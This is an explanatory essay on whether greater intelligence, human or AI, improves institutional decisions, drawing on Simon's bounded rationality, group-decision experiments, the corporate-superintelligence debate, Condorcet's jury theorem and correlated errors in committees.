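# Does More Intelligence Make Institutions Decide Better?

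## What does it mean to say that more intelligence stops improving an institution's decisions?

An institution is a lasting group of people or machines, together with its rules for gathering information, making decisions and acting. Firms, courts, committees and states are institutions, as is a health agency deciding whether to approve a new vaccine. Since at least the 1930s, economists, psychologists and scholars of public administration have studied how institutions make decisions. Capable AI raises the further question of how much better those decisions would be if the thinking inside institutions were far better than it is now.

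A vaccine manufacturer has tried its vaccine on 30,000 volunteers and followed them for two months (the figures are invented). Reviewers at the agency check the data, an advisory committee debates them, and a director approves or rejects the vaccine. If all these people became much more intelligent overnight, the reviewers would find statistical mistakes they now miss, think of patient groups nobody had examined, and finish the review in days. They would still not know whether protection lasts three years, because no volunteer received the vaccine more than two months ago. And a committee member who fears rare side effects might fully understand a colleague's concern about deaths from delay and still vote the other way.

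Intelligence here means the ability to achieve goals across many kinds of task. Researchers measure it in people with cognitive tests and in AI with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a theoretical model of firms that employ people and AI, uses much the same definition but points out that benchmarks score one agent in isolation, whereas organisations compete in an economy. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) argues that much of the human capacity to solve problems lies in norms, procedures and offices that remain when the people who hold those offices leave. If the agency has a rule that two separate teams must review every trial, the rule remains after everyone who wrote it has retired, and it stays the same when the reviewers become more intelligent.

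Decision quality is how well a choice serves the institution's stated goals, given what could have been known at the time. The marginal return to intelligence is how much a little more intelligence improves decisions, or results, with everything else held fixed. A threshold is a level of intelligence beyond which more intelligence improves decisions too little to matter, or not at all. A complement is an input that another input needs to be useful, as the reviewers' skill needs trial data and the director's judgement needs legal authority. The bottleneck is the complement in shortest supply, such as time when the question is whether protection lasts, and it determines the result however much the agency adds of the other inputs.

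Imas and colleagues illustrate a bottleneck with a firm that needs both coding and writing. The firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its average coding skill, *c*, and its average writing skill, *w*, or 2/(1/*c* + 1/*w*). A coder working alone, with skill 9 in coding and 1 in writing, has a competence of 1.8. Doubling her coding skill to 18 raises her competence only to 1.89, and no amount of coding skill would bring it to 2. Raising her writing skill from 1 to 2, with her coding still at 9, brings it to 3.27. The return to improving one skill therefore depends on the level of the other, and a small return today may become a large one if the weaker skill improves.

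### Bounded rationality

Herbert Simon, an American political scientist who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1978, developed the theory that thinking is scarce and that organisations exist largely because of this scarcity. His *Rationality, bounded* (2008), an entry in the *New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, defines bounded rationality as rational choice that takes into account the decision-maker's limited knowledge and computational capacity.

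In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), Simon described a puzzle he had met in Milwaukee in 1934–5. The school board and the public works department jointly ran the city's playgrounds. Their heads seemed to agree about the aims of the programme, yet they quarrelled continually over how to divide money between upkeep and play supervision. According to economics textbooks, they should have shifted funds until the last dollar brought the same return in either use. They could not do this because nobody could measure what a dollar produced, and because one man saw a playground as a green space in a crowded city while the other saw it as a place where children played under adult guidance.

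Simon's 1947 book *Administrative Behavior* generalised from such cases. *Herbert A. Simon* (Simonsen, 1994) collects passages from it that list three ways people fall short of full rationality. They have only fragmentary knowledge of the consequences of each choice, they anticipate imperfectly how they will value those consequences, and they think of very few of the possible alternatives. Without these limits, Simon wrote, administrative theory would be "barren", consisting only of the instruction to pick whatever achieves the goals most completely.

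The book mostly described the ideal that human rationality falls short of. Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), which uses the terms "limited" and "approximate" rationality, added an account of how people choose despite these limits. A man selling his house could in principle compute the best price to hold out for each day, but he would need the probability of every offer on every later day. So he sets a high price, adjusts it as he sees what buyers offer, and sells to the first buyer who meets it. Simon's term for searching this way, until an option is good enough, is satisficing. It can require far less computation than finding the best option. Simon estimated that there are about 10<sup>24</sup> legal ways to play the next sixteen moves, eight by each player, from the middle of a chess game. When he looked for a clearly winning position instead of the best one, he had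 to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each of the two positions he tried.

In Simon's account, people's standard for "good enough" rises when they find satisfactory options easily and falls when they do not. A more intelligent agency that found acceptable vaccine policies quickly would presumably start to demand better ones.

In his 1955 paper, Simon remarked that if one assumes the full rationality of classical economics, the problems of a firm's internal structure "largely disappear". His Nobel lecture describes modern organisations as "machinery for coping with the limits of man's abilities to comprehend and compute". Greater intelligence alone would not make this machinery unnecessary, because classical rationality requires more than computing power. It also requires knowledge of every alternative and its consequences, certainty about how one will value them, and a single scale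 on which to compare them. Greater intelligence supplies the computing and helps with the search for alternatives, but it does not by itself supply facts that nobody has yet collected or give a committee one scale of values. In 1955 Simon thought that theorists had never satisfactorily treated the case of a group whose members want different things.

*Artificial Organisations* (2026) extends the argument to AI. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, which the paper treats as directly analogous to human bounded rationality. It concludes that designers who want reliable groups of AI agents should work on the group's structure rather than its members' training. The analogy is reasonable, but it isn't enough to support the conclusion, because designers also need to know whether it is easier to organise around the limit or to raise it.

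### Four claims that people run together

Someone who doubts that more intelligence would improve institutions may have any of four claims in mind.

One claim is that institutions are already more capable than any individual. Heukelom (2006), in *What Simon Says*, takes the centre of Simon's work to be the idea that people organise themselves to reach a degree of rationality that none could reach alone. The dispute over whether corporations already count as superintelligences is also about this claim. It compares a group with a person at one moment, so it doesn't imply anything about what happens when the members improve. A vaccine agency could be far more capable than its best reviewer and still gain a great deal from better reviewers.

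The claim of diminishing returns is that each additional unit of intelligence improves decisions less than the one before. The stronger threshold claim is that beyond some level, more intelligence brings no worthwhile improvement. The claim of harm is that more intelligence can make decisions worse, for instance because cleverer reviewers are better at defending the conclusion they wanted from the start. Harm does not require a threshold, since decisions could in principle get worse with the first increase in intelligence.

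Diminishing returns and thresholds are the easiest pair to confuse. The table gives invented numbers for two imaginary agencies that each make 1,000 decisions. A decision is "sound" if it was right given the evidence available at the time.

| Level of intelligence | Agency A: sound decisions | Gain from last step | Agency B: sound decisions | Gain from last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 680 | – | 680 | – |
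| 1 | 840 | 160 | 840 | 160 |
| 2 | 920 | 80 | 920 | 80 |
| 3 | 960 | 40 | 920 | 0 |
| 4 | 980 | 20 | 920 | 0 |
| 5 | 990 | 10 | 920 | 0 |

Returns diminish in both agencies, but only agency B has a threshold, at level 2. In agency A, every step halves the number of errors. Its last ten sound decisions are probably "too small to matter" if they are about parking permits, but they do matter if they are about vaccines that millions of people will take.

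The agencies match in the first three rows, so an observer who had seen only those levels could not tell them apart. Human intelligence may well span only the first few rows of such a table. If so, even excellent studies of human institutions would not settle whether the threshold claim holds for minds beyond the human range.

The left-hand column is also a problem, because intelligence has no natural unit. Respacing the levels could make agency A's gains look constant, so claims of diminishing returns always depend on a scale, such as points on a test or money spent on computing. Agency B's flat stretch would stay flat however the levels were spaced, and a stretch where decisions got worse would still slope downwards.

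### Three ways of adding intelligence

An agency can hire more intelligent members, who will read the data better but work under the same deadlines and voting rules. It can appoint a more intelligent leader. A director can change the rules, which reviewers cannot, but she sees mostly summaries written by other people, so she may have poor information to work with. Or the agency can give some or all of its work to machines.

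In Imas and colleagues' model, the supply of human expertise is fixed, but a firm can run as many copies of an AI agent as it will pay for. They also distinguish AI that works inside human firms from firms made up only of AI agents. Human employment falls gradually when AI displaces workers inside human firms, but it can fall suddenly when AI firms outcompete human ones.

"Cleverer" has two senses as well. Imas and colleagues distinguish competence, how well a member does the tasks themselves, from coordination, the ability to fit the work and knowledge of many members together. In their model, more competence raises output per worker at every size of firm, while better coordination lets a firm grow larger before its output per worker starts to fall. Most tests of people and most benchmarks of AI measure competence, so even if higher scores did not help an institution, better coordination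 might have.

The definition of a marginal return also requires everything else to stay fixed, which rarely happens in human institutions. A ministry that recruits more able graduates usually changes its pay and its tasks at the same time. Experiments with AI agents can change the agents' intelligence while keeping the institution the same. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (Han, 2026) varied the capability of the models and the structure of the group separately, and found that structure helped where it repaired a failure in how the group built up shared information. Structure lost its advantage under some conditions, such as when a stronger model could do the same job directly.

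What to expect from advanced AI depends partly on where institutions are on the curve. If most are still on the steep part, systems much cleverer than people could quickly improve medicine, management and government. If most are near a threshold, such systems would change little until someone supplied the missing complement, and money would do more good in trials, data and better rules than in better models. *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario*, by the economist Tyler Cowen, excerpts an essay in which Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, urges people to think in terms of "marginal returns to intelligence". Imas and colleagues use their model to explain why large gains in AI capability have so far brought little economic change. They argue that current systems do many tasks well but still coordinate poorly. They stress that their scenarios follow from the model's assumptions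 and are not forecasts.

### Why decision quality is hard to measure

These claims can be tested only if someone can tell a good decision from a bad one. Luck is the most familiar obstacle. Suppose the evidence indicates a 1 in 50 chance of a serious hidden side effect, and the expected benefit justifies the risk. Approval is then the right decision, even though it will end in a scandal one time in fifty.

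Luck averages out over many decisions, but institutions seldom make enough comparable ones. Suppose one agency decides soundly 92 per cent of the time and another 96 per cent, which puts them one step apart in the table. To tell them apart under the usual conventions (a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference), a statistician would need about 550 decisions from each. An agency that decides on ten vaccines a year would take 55 years to make that many, and the calculation assumes that someone can score every decision correctly afterwards.

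Often nobody can tell whether an institution made the better decision, because nobody sees what the alternative would have led to. If an agency approves a vaccine, doctors report the side effects, but if it refuses, no register lists the people whom the vaccine would have saved. An agency that learned only from such records would become too cautious.

Simon's *The Proverbs of Administration* (1946) offers a clear standard: among options that cost the same, choose the one that achieves most, and among options that achieve the same, choose the cheapest. The standard presupposes agreement on goals, or what counts as achievement, and the two officials in Milwaukee lacked that agreement. The same essay observes that language and technique determine whether fire protection is a purpose in its own right or a part of public safety. *Administrative Behavior* concedes, in a line that Simonsen quotes,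 that the efficiency criterion "neither solves nor avoids" the problem of comparing different values.

One option is to judge the deliberation instead of the choice. In *From substantive to procedural rationality*, Simon distinguishes substantive rationality, how well a choice fits given goals under given constraints, from procedural rationality, how sound the reasoning behind it was. An auditor can check whether an institution looked at the right data and asked the obvious questions. But an institution can follow an impeccable procedure and still choose badly, and more intelligence may only make it better at documenting its decisions.

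Researchers therefore use indirect measures of decision quality. Some give groups puzzles with known answers, which are easy to score but leave out conflicts over goals. Some compare the prices that different public bodies pay for the same product. The goal is fairly clear in that case, although a low price may come with late delivery. Economists often use productivity, or output per unit of input, which depends on equipment, demand and much else besides the quality of decisions.

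Forecast accuracy is an attractive measure because forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened, though a good decision requires more than a good forecast. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) finds that markets of AI agents pool information more accurately on average when the agents are more intelligent. The improvement comes almost entirely from the markets with large errors. At the 80th percentile of error, higher average intelligence reduced the error significantly (a coefficient of −0.069, *p* < 0.01). It had no detectable effect in the median market, which the paper interprets as a ceiling on accuracy, although failing to detect an effect does not show that there is none. Whether more intelligence appears to stop improving forecasts therefore depends on whether one looks at the median market or the average across markets.

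## Do institutions already outthink individuals?

A Boeing 777 has about three million parts, made by some 500 suppliers. Nobody at Boeing could design all of them, or probably even explain them all. Boeing can still build the aircraft because its process lets each engineer rely on knowledge she does not have.

An engineer designing a bracket for an airliner's wing needs to know what load it must carry, how much space it has and which metals she may use, but she does not need to understand the fuel pumps. Other engineers have set the limits she works within, and as long as everyone keeps to such limits, thousands of people can work at once. Boeing's engineers drew the 777's parts in a shared three-dimensional computer model, so they could find parts that overlapped before anyone cut metal.

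Standards save engineers from repeating one another's thinking. The designer of the bracket picks a bolt from a catalogue and trusts its listed strength. American airworthiness rules require an aircraft's structure to withstand, for at least three seconds, one and a half times the greatest load expected in service, and she can apply this margin without retracing the reasoning behind it. Tests catch mistakes that nobody noticed on paper. In January 1995 Boeing checked the combined work of everyone who had contributed to the 777's wings by bending those of a test airframe upwards until they broke, at 154 per cent of the greatest expected load.

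The process also preserves what earlier engineers learned, often from accidents. In 1954 two Comets, the first model of jet airliner in commercial service, broke up in flight. Investigators put another Comet in a water tank and repeatedly pressurised its cabin until metal fatigue tore it open. Aircraft designers have tested cabins for fatigue ever since, so engineers benefit from the lesson even if they have never heard of the Comet.

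The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins described the same thing on a smaller scale in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), his study of navigation aboard a US Navy ship. Near land, two sailors take the bearings of landmarks, a third writes them down and a fourth draws them as lines on a chart. The ship is where the lines cross. If three lines form a large triangle instead of nearly meeting at a point, someone has made a mistake. Hutchins called this distributed cognition, in which the team and its instruments carry out a calculation that no sailor does in his head.

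Joseph Henrich, another anthropologist, applies a similar idea to whole societies in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). He argues that people owe their success mainly to a "collective brain", the know-how that connected groups accumulate over generations. One of his cases is the Burke and Wills expedition, whose stranded members wasted away in the Australian interior in 1861 while eating nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people knew how to prepare safely. The explorers didn't know the method and failed to work it out in time. The case is good evidence that inherited knowledge matters, but it doesn't show how much better a cleverer explorer would have done.

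### The two watchmakers

Simon (1962) used a parable in *The Architecture of Complexity* to explain why complex things so often consist of stable smaller parts. Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, make watches of 1,000 parts, and customers keep telephoning them. Tempus builds each watch in a single sequence, so if he puts it down to answer the phone, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. Each watch takes him 100 + 10 + 1 = 111 small assemblies, and when the phone rings he loses only the assembly he is working on.

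Suppose each man has a 1% chance of getting a call while adding a part. Tempus then finishes a 1,000-part watch in about 44 of every million attempts, while Hora finishes nine out of ten of the assemblies he starts. Tempus needs about 20,000 times as many attempts per completed assembly and loses about 20 times as much work at each interruption, but Hora has to complete 111 times as many assemblies. Simon combined these ratios and concluded that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long to finish a watch.

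The figure is about twice what it should be. Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, a set of teaching notes for an MIT course on computer systems, explains that Simon should have counted the work lost per completed assembly, and not per interruption. The notes also give a correct derivation. Let *S<sub>k</sub>* be the average number of steps needed to get *k* parts in place. Adding the last part takes *T* = 1/(1 − *p*) tries on average, and before each try the watchmaker must put the other *k* − 1 parts together. So

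*S<sub>k</sub>* = *T* + *T* × *S*<sub>*k*−1</sub>, with *S*<sub>0</sub> = 0,

which works out as *S<sub>k</sub>* = (*T<sup>k</sup>* − 1)/*p*. Tempus needs 2,316,257 steps for a watch. Hora needs about 10.57 steps for each of his 111 assemblies, or 1,174 in all, which makes him 1,973 times as fast. *Artificial Organisations* still repeats the figure of four thousand.

Hora's advantage depends heavily on how often the phone rings. If it rings once per 1,000 steps instead of once per 100, the same formula gives 1,720 steps for Tempus and 1,116 for Hora, so Hora is only about one and a half times as fast.

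The interruptions could also represent a worker's own slips, which a more able worker would presumably make less often. If slips become a tenth as frequent, Tempus needs 1,720 steps instead of 2.3 million, while Hora needs 1,116 instead of 1,174, only 5 per cent fewer. A good structure can therefore make better members less valuable, because it already keeps most mistakes from wasting much work.

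Hora works alone, so his gain comes entirely from how he arranges the work. Saltzer points out that such arrangements also make delegation possible. No single office could invent a different name for every computer on the internet, but one office can assign "edu", the holder of "edu" can assign "mit", and someone at MIT can name the machines in one laboratory. Saltzer also warns that the right way to divide a system can be very hard to find among thousands of plausible wrong ones. Finding it takes intelligence, so intelligence may matter more in the person who designs the work than in the people who carry it out.

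### Groups against individuals

For about a century, psychologists have compared individuals with small groups rather than with organisations as large as Boeing. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*, an incomplete survey by its own description, summarises several of the early experiments.

In 1932 Shaw timed individuals and groups of four on spatial, logical and verbal puzzles. On the puzzles that anyone solved, the groups did much better, mostly because they succeeded more often. Part of this advantage comes from having more people try. If one person in five can solve a puzzle, there is a 59 per cent chance that at least one of four people working separately will solve it. But Shaw also saw group members correcting each other. On two puzzles that nobody solved, most of the suggestions that groups rejected were wrong, and usually someone other than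 the proposer rejected them.

Taylor and Faust (1952) had individuals, pairs and groups of four play a game like Twenty Questions. Pairs and groups of four both did better than individuals, but groups of four did no better than pairs. A good question in this game depends on the answers to earlier ones, so players cannot divide the work, which may be why the extra players did not help. Gordon (1924), by contrast, found that larger groups did better than smaller ones when she averaged people's estimates of an object's weight. The averages were also more accurate than individual estimates. Averaging cancels out random errors and does not require anyone to follow another person's reasoning.

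Thorndike (1938) found that groups beat individuals at solving crosswords but not at making them. Several people can solve different clues at once, and the crossing letters expose wrong answers. Someone making a crossword has to keep the whole grid in view, since one changed word can spoil several others.

Two later experiments came closer to the work of a real institution. Alan Blinder had been vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, whose committee sets interest rates. He left believing that committees were slow to act, and tested this with John Morgan. Blinder and Morgan (2000), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One?*, first gave 100 people, mostly Princeton undergraduates, a purely statistical problem. Each player drew balls from an electronic urn that began half red and half blue. At some point in the first ten draws the mix changed to 70–30, and the player had to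 say which colour had become more common. Players started with 40 points, gained 60 for a correct answer, and lost one for each draw of delay. They played both alone and in groups of five.

In Blinder and Morgan's experiment, groups averaged 86.8 points and individuals 83.7. Even a perfect strategy could not average more than 89.25, so groups closed more than half the gap between individual play and the best possible play. Groups named the right colour 89.3 per cent of the time, against 84.3 per cent for individuals, and did not need significantly more draws. Their lead in points shrank somewhat when Blinder and Morgan left out the early rounds, in which players were still learning.

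In Blinder and Morgan's second experiment, students set interest rates in a simulated economy, and groups again did better without needing more information before they acted. "No slower" here refers to the number of draws or simulated quarters, not minutes. Blinder and Morgan were fairly sure that groups took longer by the clock in the urn game. According to the abstract of the 2005 version, *Are two heads better than one?*, the results did not fit the idea that a group simply follows its average, median or best player.

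Lombardelli, Proudman and Talbot (2005), in *Committees Versus Individuals*, ran a similar game at the London School of Economics with 170 students in 34 committees of five. A player started each period with 100 points and lost 40 for every percentage point by which output or inflation missed its target. The students played four rounds alone, eight as a committee and four more alone. In the committee rounds the computer applied the members' median vote.

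| Who set interest rates | Average score |
|---|---|
| A benchmark rule based on the true equations | 85 |
| The best committee | 83 |
| The best individual player | 71 |
| All committees | 68 |
| The best member of each committee, playing alone | 65 |
| All individuals, last four rounds | 51 |
| All individuals, all eight rounds | 41 |

Scores fell when the students went back to playing alone, so practice does not fully explain the committees' advantage. Some of it came from the voting rule, since one or two wild votes have little effect on a median. But the committees also scored 12.9 points more than their median member did in the last solo rounds, and Lombardelli and colleagues attribute this to members learning from one another's votes. Committees that could discuss their decisions did no better than those that could only see each other's votes. They averaged 67 and 69 respectively,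 a difference that could easily be chance.

It is less certain that the committees beat their best member. The lead of 68 to 65 is weak evidence (*t* = 1.51), and it disappears if the best member is chosen by scores in the last four rounds, when everyone had practised. The comparison is a little unfair to the committees, because whoever comes top of five over a few rounds was probably lucky as well as good. Nobody knows beforehand who will come top, so Lombardelli and colleagues still recommend committees.

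Adding members soon stopped helping much in this sort of task too. In *Leadership in Groups*, Blinder and Morgan repeated their monetary experiment and found that groups of eight did only very slightly better than groups of four.

People often cite a 1999 chess game as evidence that groups do not combine their members' intelligence. Garry Kasparov, then the world's top-ranked player, played over the internet against tens of thousands of people, who voted on each of their moves, and he won after 62 moves. The game was a harder test than the experiments, because the crowd had to beat the strongest player in the world, who was not on its side, whereas the students' committees had to beat only their own members. Although the crowd lost, it surely played far better than its average voter would have alone.

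These results suggest that groups gain most where people can divide the work or check each other's errors, and least where one person has to keep a whole line of thought in mind. The evidence for the second claim is thin. It comes mostly from Thorndike's crossword-makers and one chess game, and none of these studies took a single task and varied only how easily people could divide it. Setting interest rates also fits the pattern badly. Each decision depends on earlier ones and can't be split up, yet committees did well, apparently because they could correct errors. Nearly all the participants in the monetary experiments were students who worked together for an hour or two, so the results may not apply to a firm with 100,000 employees and a century of records.

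### Are corporations superintelligent?

Some writers think institutions already outthink individuals. Kuipers (2012), a computer scientist, describes corporations as artificial creatures that take part in society as intelligent agents. The economist Glen Weyl goes further, arguing in a talk reported in Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years. His reason is that corporations, democracies, religions and cultures "manifest capabilities that humans do not have on their own". One of his examples is kaizen, the Japanese practice of continuous improvement. Factories gave line workers carefully chosen information about the wider production process, and the workers became better at improving their own step.

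Weyl also uses the word "intelligence" unusually. He cares less about whether a system completes tasks as a person would than about whether it monitors its own functioning and responds to new information by some internal logic. A heating system with a thermostat and a fault sensor partly meets that description. If intelligence means the ability to achieve goals, his claim needs more support than he gives it.

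The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence combines many lesser minds into a system that far outperforms anything that exists today across many fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks vastly better. AISafety.info, a website that introduces newcomers to AI risk, suggests that corporations come closest to the collective kind, since they can do enormous tasks that can be split into pieces small enough for one person. But no number of programmers could write an operating system in a minute, and ten thousand average physicists, it suggests, would probably have failed to invent general relativity as Einstein did.

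The physicists are only a thought experiment. In a comment under AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent*, a reader replies that ordinary minds, if organised cleverly enough, might emulate a greater one. This seems right in principle, since enough clerks with pencils could work through the steps of any computer program. But they would take so long that we can learn very little about actual firms from this possibility.

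A simple model shows why more people are a poor substitute for better ones when the task is to have one good idea. In the model, the quality of a person's ideas varies around an average of 100, with a standard deviation of 15, and a group always picks the best idea any member has. Ten people reach about 123 on average, a hundred people 138 and a thousand people 149, so each tenfold increase in numbers adds less than the one before. Raising every member's average by 15 points would lift the group of a hundred to 153, above the 149 that a thousand people reach without the improvement.

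Even these figures overstate how well real groups do, because colleagues with the same training tend to have the same ideas, and a group can pick the best idea only if it recognises it. A committee of professional Go players would probably have voted down one of the strongest moves of the 2016 match between the program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. When AlphaGo played the move, the 37th of the second game, expert commentators thought it looked like a mistake.

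Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of superintelligent AI since the early 2000s, accepts that corporations are superhuman at some things. *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, a page on Arbital, the reference site he helped to found, says that Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But it argues that corporations have much less of an advantage in strategy. A company the size of Microsoft trying to win at Go in 2010 could have let its strongest player play, but it could not have done much better than that player alone.

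Yudkowsky's main objection rests on the concept of efficiency, which Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines. An agent is efficient relative to you if you cannot systematically predict which way its estimates will be wrong, and cannot think of a strategy that would serve its goals better than the one it chose. Share prices come close to meeting the first condition over short periods, because almost nobody can reliably predict that a large company's shares will rise 10 per cent next month, but corporations meet neither condition. Yudkowsky points out that a company's share price often jumps when the company dismisses its chief executive or abandons a policy that many investors had long considered a mistake. The investors could see the error but had no way to profit from correcting it, so it persisted. He argues that a firm is not a superintelligence if outsiders can regularly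 see better strategies than the one it is following.

The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it depends heavily on the word "often", and Yudkowsky offers no count. Outsiders also say that firms are making mistakes when they are not, and people forget those cases. An unsigned reply on the same Arbital page accepts that corporations fail the test but doubts that this matters. People who compare corporations with AI usually mean systems that are smarter than humans in some ways, and such systems can be powerful or dangerous long before they are smarter in every way. Another reply, posted under the AI Impacts survey, adds that a firm may be inefficient compared with a market that pools the knowledge of millions, yet efficient compared with some of the people who try to control it.

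*Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* quotes a conversation in which Luke Muehlhauser objected that organisations are not better than people at everything people do, such as composing music or proving theorems. The essay responds that only the skills relevant to an organisation's own goals should count. That standard is too easy, because a pocket calculator would meet it.

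Weyl and Kuipers are right that institutions exceed individuals in the range and volume of what they can do, and the 777 alone shows this. The experiments also show that small groups usually judge better than their average member, but only sometimes as well as their best. Neither finding means that an institution judges a single hard question better than one able person could. Yudkowsky has the stronger case on that point, though his evidence is mostly anecdotal. Institutions make mistakes that individuals can see, so their decisions could still improve. But these mistakes need not come from a lack of intelligence. When a company's shares rise because its chief executive is dismissed, he may have understood the faults of his strategy as well as any investor did, and kept to it because changing course would have cost him his job.

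## How does structure turn individual judgement into an institution's decision?

Even when everyone in an institution wants the right answer, how often they reach it together depends on the rule that combines their judgements and on whether they tend to make the same mistakes.

### Majority votes

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the oldest result on this question in 1785. A committee must choose between two options, one of which is right. Each member picks the right one with the same probability *p*, which is greater than one half. The members' errors are independent, so learning that one member is wrong doesn't change the chance that another is. Under these assumptions, a majority of an odd number of members is more likely to be right in a larger committee, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the committee grows (*Jury Theorems*, Stanford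 Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021).

Take three members who are each right 70 per cent of the time. All three are right with probability 0.7<sup>3</sup> = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7<sup>2</sup> × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4 per cent of the time. For any odd number of members *n*, the same reasoning gives

*P* = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p<sup>k</sup>* (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*−*k*</sup>, summed over every *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*,

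where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* members are right. A committee of eleven then performs as follows.

| Accuracy of each member | Accuracy of the majority | Gain from last step | Wrong decisions per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.25 | – | 7,535 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 5,000 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 2,465 |
| 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.17 | 782 |
| 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 117 |
| 0.9 | 0.9997 | 0.01 | 3 |

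The gains shrink quickly as members' accuracy rises above 50 per cent. Improving every member from 50 to 60 per cent makes the majority right in 25 more decisions out of a hundred, while improving them from 80 to 90 per cent adds only one more. The gains shrink because a member's vote changes the outcome only when the other ten split five to five. This happens in about a quarter of decisions when everyone is guessing, but in only about one in 670 when everyone is right 90 per cent of the time.

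However, the last step in the table is the most effective when measured by errors. It halves each member's error rate and cuts the committee's from 117 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000.

The first row shows that voting can also make decisions worse. When each member is right 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right only 25 per cent of the time, and a larger committee of such members would be right even less often.

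Few committees have equally able members. Suppose one member is right 90 per cent of the time and two others 60 per cent. A majority vote of the three is right 79 per cent of the time, so the institution would do better to let the expert decide alone. If the expert became infallible, her accuracy would rise by 10 percentage points but the committee's would rise by only about 5, to 84 per cent, because her colleagues would still outvote her whenever they were both wrong.

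### Shared errors

The assumption of independence fails more often than people expect. A secret ballot stops members from copying one another, but the Stanford Encyclopedia points out that it doesn't make their errors independent, because they often rely on the same evidence, methods and concepts. For example, if the volunteers in a vaccine trial were unusually healthy, everyone who reads the trial report may underestimate the side effects.

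Suppose a committee of eleven decides by majority vote. In nine decisions out of ten, the evidence favours the truth and each member is right 80 per cent of the time. In the tenth, the evidence is misleading and each member is right only 30 per cent of the time. The majority is then right in 89.7 per cent of all decisions. Adding thousands of members would raise this only to 90 per cent, because a very large committee is almost always right when the evidence is good and almost always wrong when it is misleading. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the general result that, under fairly mild assumptions, a committee's accuracy approaches the share of cases in which the evidence favours the truth, plus half the share in which it favours neither side, as the committee grows.

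How much cleverer members help this committee depends on which cases they improve on. If their accuracy on the ordinary cases rises from 80 to 90 per cent, the average member's overall accuracy rises by nine points, but the committee's rises by only one, to 90.8 per cent. If instead their accuracy on the cases with misleading evidence rises from 30 to 60 per cent, the average member gains only three points, but the committee gains almost seven, reaching 96.5 per cent. An agency that hired people by their average score would therefore choose the people who help the committee less.

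For numerical estimates, such as how many doses a country will need, a simple formula shows what shared errors cost. Suppose *n* people make estimates that are right on average, their errors all have the same variance σ<sup>2</sup>, and the correlation between any two people's errors is *r*. The error of their average then has variance σ<sup>2</sup>(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. Independent people would need to number only

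*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

to do equally well, and this is the group's effective number of independent opinions. With *r* = 0 it equals *n*. With *r* = 0.2, ten people are worth 3.6 independent ones and a hundred people are worth 4.8. As *n* grows the formula approaches 1/*r*, so at this correlation no crowd, however large, is worth more than five independent people.

Replacing forecasters with more accurate ones can make their average forecast worse if the new forecasters' errors are more alike. Suppose an agency averages the forecasts of ten people, each with a typical error (a standard deviation) of 10 per cent. If the correlation between their errors is 0.2, the average has a typical error of 5.3 per cent. The agency then replaces them with ten abler people whose typical error is 8 per cent. If the correlation stays the same, the error of the average falls to 4.2 per cent. But if the new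 forecasters all learned the same method at the same university, and the correlation between their errors is 0.5, it rises to 5.9 per cent. The average gets worse whenever the new correlation is above about 0.38. Copies of one AI model may well make errors this similar.

When members share what they know in discussion, they become individually more accurate, but they also come to rely on the same sources, so their remaining errors become more alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia conjectures that discussion usually improves individual judgement, but says it sometimes spreads misleading evidence or lets people follow a bad leader. Discussion did not help in Lombardelli and colleagues' monetary game, perhaps because the two effects roughly cancelled out, though the experiment measured neither.

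### Two reviewers and two rules

A majority vote treats both kinds of mistake alike, whether approving a bad project or rejecting a good one. Institutions often care more about avoiding one kind, and can choose a rule accordingly. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two such rules, hierarchy and polyarchy. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if one reviewer approves it and then a second does too. In a polyarchy, either reviewer can approve a project alone, as when an inventor refused by one bank gets a loan from another.

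Suppose two reviewers assess 100 good projects and 100 bad ones, and each independently judges 80 per cent of each kind correctly. If both must approve, 64 per cent of the good projects (0.8 × 0.8) and 4 per cent of the bad ones (0.2 × 0.2) go ahead. If either may approve, a project is stopped only when both reject it, so 96 per cent of the good projects and 36 per cent of the bad ones go ahead. The table also shows the results when training raises the reviewers' accuracy to 90 per cent. Its last two columns give the total earned if each good project that goes ahead earns 1 unit and each bad one loses 1 unit or 5.

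| Reviewers' accuracy | Rule | Good projects accepted | Bad projects accepted | Total if a bad project loses 1 | Total if a bad project loses 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Both must approve | 64 | 4 | 60 | 44 |
| 80% | Either may approve | 96 | 36 | 60 | −84 |
| 90% | Both must approve | 81 | 1 | 80 | 76 |
| 90% | Either may approve | 99 | 19 | 80 | 4 |

Both rules produce 40 mistakes with the weaker reviewers and 20 with the better ones. Changing the rule only exchanges one kind of mistake for the other, so if both kinds are equally harmful, only better reviewers can improve the results.

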